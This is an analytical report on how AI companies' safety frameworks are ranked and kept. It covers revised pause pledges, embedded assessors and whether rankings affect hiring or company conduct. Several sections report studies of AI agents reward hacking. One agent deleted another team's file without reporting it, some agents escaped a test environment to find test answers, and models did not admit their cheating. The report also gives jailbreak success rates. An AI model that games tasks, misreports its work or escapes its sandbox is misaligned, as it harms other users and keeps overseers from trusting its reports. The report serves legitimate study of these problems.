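| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

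Eight of these companies also appear in SaferAI's 2025 study, and their rankings in the two studies are similar (rank correlation 0.86). Companies with stronger frameworks tended to have documented more of what they promised the White House. This is some of the most direct evidence that companies with better plans keep more of their promises, but it is weaker than it looks because publishing more raises a company's score in both studies. Wang and colleagues included safety frameworks among the documents they searched. Their six top companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose technical reports are partly meant to help companies meet such commitments.

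A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Just one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so a company could protect its model weights well, keep the details secret from potential thieves, and still score zero on weight security.

The study's scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or images, including Anthropic, got credit for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, Anthropic would have met 20 of 26, or 77%, the same as Google's score. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to reward constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

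A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did, since the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did about each commitment six months after making it, partly to find out whether the commitments made a difference.

### Promises that companies broke or kept late

xAI had committed to sharing the results of its model evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework, from February 2025, had also contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final framework in August, those thresholds were gone, although it still set limits on some other test results. xAI had also replaced firm wording with "may" in several places. In the draft, it would notify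 law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and in the final version it "may" do so.

SaferAI lowered xAI's scores because of the weaker wording, but still gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader who saw only that score would have had no reason to suspect that xAI had released its main model without a safety report.

OpenAI's case from 2024 is less clear-cut. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company promised a public scorecard showing its models' risk level in each category, before and after safeguards. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model did not score above "medium" in any category. It then added a "Risk Scorecard" to its website, but this gave a single overall rating. Critics complained that OpenAI was taking credit for following its framework while leaving out what the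 framework required. About three months after the release, OpenAI published a system card with test results and ratings by category, which kept most of the promise but came too late to help anyone judge the release at the time.

OpenAI had also described its own rule as stricter than it was. In public statements that year, it said it would not release a model that crossed the "medium" threshold until it had added sufficient protections. The framework required this only at "high", so OpenAI could have released a model just below "high" with no added protections.

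It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It made the pledge when it announced its Superalignment team, and many people assumed the team would get the computing power. Critics later complained that the team had not received the promised share. OpenAI told American senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The four years run until 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge's literal terms.

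These cases became known because they involved public documents or departing staff. Anyone can notice that a model card is missing, but outsiders may never find out that a company skipped an internal review or let too many employees handle its model weights. Broken promises to publish are therefore probably overrepresented among the known breaches, and a company with no known breaches may have promised things that outsiders can't check.

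### When a company rewrites its plan

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version of the policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic explained the change at length. Its staff blamed competition and said the old policy had created pressure to declare models free of dangerous capabilities. If that pressure was real, a stronger promise could lead to worse conduct, because a company that must stop when a test goes badly has a motive to make the test easier to pass.

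The earlier promise was also conditional. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the 2025 version that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, has given the general argument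 for such clauses, which is that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

This is a reasonable concern for any one company, but risk can build up when rivals both have such clauses. Suppose two companies each allow their next model to be 5% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though both companies have followed their own rules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the changes to pause pledges as a "moving goalpost", and the Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change.

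Pauses are not the only commitments to have changed. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found several differences:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |
| Updating the argument that a model is safe | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if it considers this necessary |
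| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Comparison with competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify release |

Each change made the framework harder to check. An outside evaluator with the right data could test whether progress had doubled, but Google DeepMind decides what counts as "substantially". However, the Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use. A ranking that adds up these gains and losses might show no change, even though the company had promised to watch for more dangers and had become less specific about what it would do.

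It is hard to tell adaptation from retreat when ranking safety plans, because a plan's text does not show whether the company's practice has changed. Google DeepMind might have kept its three councils and just stopped naming them. Its original doubling threshold might also have been a poor measure of danger.

Scoring the text of a plan can penalise honesty. Suppose two companies would both keep developing a dangerous model if a rival was about to overtake them. One deletes its commitment to pause and explains why, while the other leaves an identical commitment in place. A ranking based on documents would place the company that kept the commitment higher, although the other gave a more accurate account of what it would do. But deleting the commitment also takes away a standard to which employees and outsiders could have held the company.

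The timing of a change and the reasons given for it offer some evidence of whether it is a retreat. xAI removed its thresholds the month after it released a model that had exceeded some of them, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. That looks much more like retreat than Anthropic's revision does. Anthropic did give up a stronger commitment, but openly and with reasons that others could dispute. Raters could score a company's explanation separately from the commitment itself, so that a company would lose points once for a candid retreat and twice for an unexplained one.

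### How often the models cheat

Another way to check a company's plan is to test what its models do. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, began publishing such tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

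Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table shows eight of them, and some of its figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
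| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places and Grok did very badly, which fits the rankings of plans. Google DeepMind's position depends on the model. The company would rank third of the four based on Gemini 4 Neon, as it does in the AI Safety Index, but last based on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average of its three models in the table is about 30%, which describes none of them well.

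Ranking companies from these results requires a rule for turning model results into a company score. Using each company's best model would favour Google DeepMind and suit a reader who plans to use that model. Using the worst would show the weakest product the company was willing to release. Weighting each model by its number of users would better reflect total harm, but would need usage figures.

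The written plan can also explain at most part of the spread in cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both came from the same company, with the same general approach to safety. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model, and not just on how capable the model is. Safety frameworks contain little about the details of training.

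There is a good argument for taking cheating seriously even on trivial tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its title, and InternetUA mentions supporting research by Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

But a cheating rate leaves out most of what a safety framework covers. A company could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that cheats at office work. It could also release an honest model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon. Gray Swan has 17 benchmarks for this reason, including tests of how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent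 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 51% against Astra and 95% against Neon. Astra is clearly better protected, but a persistent attacker would still be a serious concern for both models.

A rate also gives minor and serious cheating the same weight. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A tally of runs would count that the same as deleting a colleague's file. These agents were not the GPT-6.2 models, which appeared in November, but the example shows why a low rate would not rule out a serious incident.

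### How much the result depends on the test

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is recent, and it may not hold on other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute earlier tested models on cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find hidden text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. Forkast also reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

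OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by November, or its models may be better suited to Gray Swan's scenarios. The published rates do not show which explanation is right, because both the models and the tasks changed. The British gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 is also fairly small, at 3.5 points. If the runs were independent, its standard error would be about 2 points, so chance could account for it.

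How sternly a tester words the instructions could make a company look much better or worse. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the original instructions. It fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more when told not to.

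Asking the models whether they cheated does not solve the problem. The AI Security Institute found that they did not consistently admit it, and that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Tests of other kinds of safety have similar weaknesses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran more than 60,000 evaluations of six leading models, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a separate experiment, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. Much of that shift probably comes from the marking, because a program can read a multiple-choice answer, while another AI model has to judge an open-ended one.

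Gringras also tested the models inside scaffolds, software that organises their work on a task. One scaffold split each question among several copies of the model. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Together, those shifts could reverse the order of two models that were less than about 35 points apart.

Gringras used these results to estimate how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale from 0 (useless for telling models apart) to 1 (perfectly consistent). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is too wide to show that a combined score is worthless, but Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision about releasing a model on such a score.

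*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the same answers received very different marks depending on the marking scheme. The study gave 13 small open models the questions from five benchmarks of harmful answers, then marked the answers under each benchmark's scheme. One benchmark rated 97% of the answers to its own questions as unsafe, while another benchmark's scheme rated only about 12% of those answers as unsafe because it required specific harmful details.

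The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved a lot, one by as many as nine places. Company rankings show a similar pattern. This suggests that the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 in Gray Swan's results would probably also appear on a different test, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon isn't reliable without results from other tests.

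### People with access inside the companies

Tests of released models cannot show how a company makes decisions or what it does with unreleased models. Checking those requires access inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

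The following month, such access let METR use internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration.

Anthropic's documents showed that the company had a threshold for AI-accelerated progress and had published a risk report, and a ranking could fairly have given credit for both. But only someone with internal data could have found that the report understated how much AI was accelerating progress. Days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall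 rate of progress.

The public still has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic thought publishing it could help other developers speed up. But the arrangement goes further than any of the frameworks in SaferAI's study, in which Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. A score based on a company's older documents can therefore miss improvements in its practice.

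In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI, which might let it compare a system card with the test results behind it or examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor that finds no problem with one safeguard may never have seen another, so the scope matters when reading their reports.

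The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor allowed to see internal records could check whether the right people approved a release, whether the company finished its tests beforehand and who had access to the model weights. Someone reading only the company's framework has to trust its promises on these points.

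How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring. An audit may check only whether a company followed its procedures. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for outside reviews about once a year but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company with a dangerously high threshold could pass such a review every year.

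The agreement covers only five of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, leaving out the four that had published no safety framework.

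## Do rankings change where people choose to work?

When Kabir Kumar proposed AI-Plans, which ranks alignment plans by the criticism they attract, he asked who would want to work for the lowest-ranked company. *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* adds that the creator of the careers site aisafety.careers intended to integrate it with the ranking.

A low rank drives candidates away only if they see the ranking, believe it, care enough about safety to act on it and have a comparable offer elsewhere. It puts pressure on the company only if the company also learns why they stayed away. As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of a low-ranked company's candidates see the ranking, 60% of those believe it, half of the believers would turn down a job over it, and half of those have a comparable offer. The company would lose 4.5% of its candidates. If one in five of them explained why, the company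 would hear the reason from fewer than one candidate in a hundred. No published study appears to have measured the real percentages for any safety ranking.

### Who sees a ranking and believes it

Career advisers can bring a ranking to people who would never have looked for one. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends AI Lab Watch for comparing companies. It also lists the order, with Anthropic first, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Microsoft far behind. That order dates from an update in August 2024. By July 2025 AI Lab Watch had put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, so a candidate who relied on the guide would have had second and third place reversed.

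The nonprofit's job board reaches people closer to a decision, but it filters by type of job. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It gave all three companies the same note, explaining that it includes only AI safety, policy and security roles, so the note doesn't help anyone choose between them. 80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that it endorses the role and not the organisation, and that its staff normally spend less than a minute on a role at an organisation they know well. A hurried reader could still take a listing as approval of the company.

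Candidates may also have better information than the rater, because many researchers know someone inside these companies and can ask what happens there. 80,000 Hours warns that such conversations can mislead, since people tend to work at companies whose decisions they believe in. It suggests looking for costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals. A ranking is probably most useful to someone with no contacts in the industry.

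### Safety, pay and freedom to publish

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 68% thought that AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority. That result doesn't show how much pay or computing power they would give up for safety.

Jan Leike's move in May 2024 is one of the clearer cases of a researcher changing employer over safety. He resigned as co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within the month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, notes that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one, and argues that a company's commitment to safety may be starting to matter in recruitment. But Leike knew OpenAI from the inside and did not need a ranking to judge its safety. Anthropic's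 founders had also left OpenAI over safety, years before anyone ranked the two companies. These cases show that a company's reputation for safety can influence where people work, but not that a published ranking can.

Data on staff movements cover far more people but give little evidence of their motives. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives Zeki's figures for four of the companies. The table adds the order of these four in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

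| Company | Order in the Index | Hires per departure | Share of people leaving Google DeepMind who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 22 | 25% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5.7 | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | about 2 | – |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 21% |

The hiring ratios are for 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. The last column covers the year to August 2026.

Anthropic leads on every measure. But people leaving Google DeepMind went to Meta more often than to OpenAI, even though every edition of the Index since July 2025 had ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Meta below it. If rankings had much influence on these people, one would expect more of them to have gone to OpenAI than to Meta.

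Anthropic's ratio is high in large part because the company is growing fast. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, against 27% at Google DeepMind. Combined with the ratio of 22 to 1, this growth implies that annual departures equal about 7% of the staff at the start of the year. With the same departure rate but Google DeepMind's growth, Anthropic's ratio would be about 5 to 1. This estimate is rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods.

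Three current and two former Google DeepMind employees gave Nolan these reasons for the recent departures: cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's researchers thought tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, might have contributed. None of these reasons is about safety, though the publication rules can overlap with it because they also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products.

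Anthropic was already attracting and keeping staff when rankings were new. According to Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Most of those two years came before the first AI Safety Index was published in December 2024.

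A company with a poor rank can also pay more to attract researchers. In July 2025, Meta began offering researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. An edition of the Index ranked Meta below xAI that same month. If some of the pay made up for a poor reputation on safety, that reputation cost Meta money even when it filled the job, and a study that counted only hires would miss the cost. But Meta was also staffing a new superintelligence lab, which alone could explain the offers.

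The people who care most about safety may reject even the highest-ranked company. If they think every leading company is reckless, a ranking is unlikely to change where they work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. In February, safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

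People can work outside the AI companies, though usually for less money. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks, universities and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. Famous researchers can choose among all of these and the companies, while a junior engineer with one offer may have no real choice.

### What the company finds out

A company would notice a resignation as public as Coxon's. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. But when a candidate reads a ranking and decides not to apply, the company doesn't find out. Even if applications fell, it would struggle to tell whether the cause was its safety record, a rival's pay or the location of its offices. A ranking is more likely to influence a company if candidates mention it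 to the recruiter when they decline.

### What college rankings do to applications

The nearest well-studied comparison is the effect of *U.S. News & World Report* rankings on applicants to American colleges and law schools. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2013) used natural experiments in how the magazine presented colleges. Moving up one place increased a college's applications by 1 percentage point when the magazine printed explicit ranks. The rankings had no effect when it listed colleges alphabetically, even if it also gave readers the quality data and the method of calculation.

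If AI researchers behave similarly, METR's unscored survey of safety frameworks would have little effect on where they work, however useful its detail. Position on the page may matter too. Hickman found that when a college fell out of the top 50, and so off the first page of the printed guide, its applications dropped by 2% to 6% without a matching drop in quality.

In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster (2006) compared each law school with itself from 1996 to 2003, so that lasting features, such as whether a school was public or private, could not explain the results. Rank significantly affected prospective students' decisions. Yet about 68% of the top 50 schools changed rank each year, mostly because of tiny differences in score. For some schools the ranking became self-fulfilling, because a fall in rank changed who applied and enrolled, which affected the next ranking.

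A safety ranking could reinforce itself in the same way. AI Lab Watch gave credit for safety research, so a company whose high rank attracted safety researchers would probably earn more points from their work.

Studies of law schools disagree. Stake and Alexeev (2015) also found that rankings had a significant effect on applicants. But Tipping the Scales' *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants’ Choices, Study Finds* describes work by Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan, who tracked 197 law schools over a decade and concluded that the rankings had been "largely irrelevant" to prospective students. They looked at the academic credentials of each incoming class, whereas Luca and Smith counted applications. Results about the incoming class matter more to an employer, because extra applications help little if the same people take the jobs.

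The effect is probably weaker in AI. One magazine dominated law-school rankings, while there are several competing safety rankings, which order the companies in the middle differently. Law students also benefit from a school's high rank even if it is wrong, because employers use the ranking when they hire graduates, but researchers get no such benefit from an employer's safety grade. And applying to one more college is cheap, whereas changing jobs can mean giving up very valuable shares.

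### How to test it

A job board could run the missing experiment by randomly showing visitors one of three versions of its listings: the usual one, one with a short description of each company's safety framework, and one with each company's rank in the AI Safety Index. Researchers would record which jobs people clicked on and applied for, then ask months later which offers they had accepted. Comparing the second version with the third would show whether rank affects people's choices more than the information behind it, as it did for colleges.

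If 12% of visitors normally click on a low-ranked company's jobs, the study would need about 3,800 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Far fewer people accept offers than click on listings, so measuring the effect on hiring would take a much larger sample or a very popular board. The choice of board also matters, because readers of 80,000 Hours probably care more about safety than most engineers do, but many may already know the rankings.

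A survey experiment would be cheaper. It could ask researchers to choose between pairs of invented job offers that differ in pay, computing power, freedom to publish and the company's safety grade, then estimate how much pay they would give up for a safety grade one step higher. People would probably give up more pay in a survey than they would with a real offer, but the experiment would at least separate the effect of the safety grade from that of the job's other attractions.

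### The case against steering people by rank

If rankings did change where people work, they might send safety-minded people to a company that is making AI more dangerous. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to join a leading AI company. It argues that these companies all mainly produce research that speeds up AI capabilities, and that none is on track to make the resulting systems safe, however much it emphasises alignment.

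80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies, including those in sales and human resources, speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It recommends that candidates avoid these roles unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for work on catastrophic risks to try out for other roles, which high pay can then make hard to leave. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, since getting the offer suggests that the candidate would do it better than the next person.

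It replies that some jobs mainly reduce risk, and that an unusually responsible company at the front of the field could do a lot of good. Such a company could develop safety practices that others copy, warn the world about dangers in its own models and keep less careful rivals from taking the lead. This argument depends on the company being responsible enough, but first place in a ranking shows only that the others scored worse.

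If everyone who cares about safety avoids the lowest-ranked company, nobody inside it will object when it cuts corners. 80,000 Hours thinks that securing powerful systems against theft is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is, but it doesn't think the same of communications work. A company's rank should therefore matter less to a security engineer choosing where to work than to a publicist.

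It is less optimistic about joining a company to change its culture. Internal complaints often make no difference and can backfire, so it treats such influence as a bonus rather than a reason to take the job.

How much an objector could achieve depends on how often the company acts on warnings and whether a colleague would give the same warning anyway. Suppose a well-ranked company acts on half of the serious warnings it gets from staff, but a colleague would have given the same warning nine times out of ten. One more cautious employee then adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the company acts. If the lowest-ranked company acts on only 10% of warnings but nobody else there would speak up, the same person adds 10 points. If it acts on only 2%, they add 2 points and would do more good at the higher-ranked company. The AI Safety Index's evidence on whistleblowing can help candidates somewhat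 in estimating this.

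## Do rankings change what companies do?

A ranking could also influence a company directly, even if nobody turns down a job there. Most obviously, it could embarrass executives, who may face questions from journalists or customers about a failing grade. Companies might also copy each other. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sat on the panel for the first AI Safety Index, released in December 2024. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute at the time, he said such evaluations can highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them.

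Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told *IEEE Spectrum* that month about another way rankings could change companies. He argued that without outside pressure on safety, other employees will see a company's safety researchers as a nuisance who slow everyone down. Once the company's public grade depends on their work, those researchers should get more money, respect and influence. He hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb.

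Outsiders can partly check the first two ideas by looking at whether low-ranked companies improve and whether good practices spread. Tegmark's idea is harder to check, because companies rarely publish their safety teams' budgets or say who won an internal argument.

### What companies did after the Index

The most direct claim of influence comes from Tegmark himself, who told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, after little or no interest at first, and took this as a sign that they care.

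| Edition | Companies graded | Replies to the survey | Companies that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 (43%) | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 (63%) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 (56%) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

The number of companies answering these surveys rose in the second half of 2025, then stopped rising as Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not answered any of them.

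Replying to the survey suggests that a company cares about its grade, but it is also an easy way to raise the grade, because replying is one of the Index's indicators. The grades therefore partly measure the Index's own influence on companies. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's replies among their progress on safety, and advised Meta to reply too. Meta did so in 2026, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped replying, and its grade in the same domain fell from C to D. Other evidence in that domain also changed, so the survey may explain only part of the rise or the fall.

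A better sign of influence would be companies following the Index's advice. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for each company to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". The table compares some of that advice with where the companies stood in June 2026.

| Advice in July 2025 | Company | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published |
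| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Google DeepMind, Meta | Some details shared, but no published policy |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | xAI | Not published |
| Publish the safety framework promised in Seoul | Zhipu AI | Not published |
| Develop and publish a safety framework | DeepSeek | Not published |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling superhuman AI | All seven | No explicit strategy, even at the top three companies |

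Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change that the Index helped to cause. The institute advised Anthropic to match OpenAI, then the only company with a published policy. By December, Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version, which it released by the following June. But Anthropic might have done the same just to imitate OpenAI. It also had a legal reason to work on its policy, because California's SB 53, which took effect between those dates, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. No company appears to have publicly credited the Index with a change.

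Embarrassment over press reports, not over a ranking, led OpenAI to publish its own policy. According to the institute, the company did so only after journalists revealed that it was using highly restrictive agreements to stop people from criticising it.

Anthropic dropped two practices despite the Index's praise for them. In July 2025, the panel commended it as the only company to have tested its flagship model's effect on bioterrorism risk in a trial with human participants. No other company copied this, and by December the institute had noted that Anthropic's latest risk assessment had no such trial either. The July edition also praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' conversations, but in August Anthropic began training on them by default.

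### Three editions of scores

If the Index were putting strong pressure on companies, their scores should rise over time. Seven companies have been in every edition since July 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
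| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose by 0.24 points and then lost most of that gain. The lowest-ranked companies did not consistently improve the most. Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai each gained about a quarter of a point over the year, while DeepSeek gained 0.10 and xAI lost 0.58.

DeepSeek's scores suggest that changes in a company's score may not reflect changes in what it does. Its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, although it had no safety framework and answered no survey throughout. Changes in the Index probably caused some of this movement. In the July 2025 edition, the institute warned that its method was rather Western-centric and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. In December it began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and the two Chinese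 companies made the largest gains in the table. Reviewers still had the explanation in 2026, when both companies' scores fell, so it cannot explain all of the movement.

The panel also changed, from six members in July 2025 to eight in December. Two of them then left and one person joined, making seven. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and someone who grades a full letter lower replaces one of them. The company's score would drop by 0.25 points in every domain and overall, which is more than OpenAI's score changed over the whole year.

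The indicators also changed. In December 2025, the institute removed two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and began counting three voluntary commitments. It also moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing, where it is one of ten indicators that determine the grade instead of one of four or five. The 2026 edition added two more indicators. The first edition is even harder to compare with the others because it had 42 indicators and covered only six companies.

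A fixed panel using fixed indicators might still demand more as models become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos, a model from the first half of 2026, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Safeguards that deserved a B for an earlier model might deserve a D for Mythos. An unchanged score could therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it improved its safeguards just fast enough to match the growing danger of its models.

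One comparison suggests that the Index's grades do little to deter companies from weakening their safety commitments. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although the company had given up its binding pause commitment in between. The panel criticised that retreat but evidently thought that other parts of the framework made up for it.

New laws make it even harder to tell whether rankings change what companies do. According to the 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that expects a regulator to read its framework has a strong reason to improve it, whether or not anyone ranks it.

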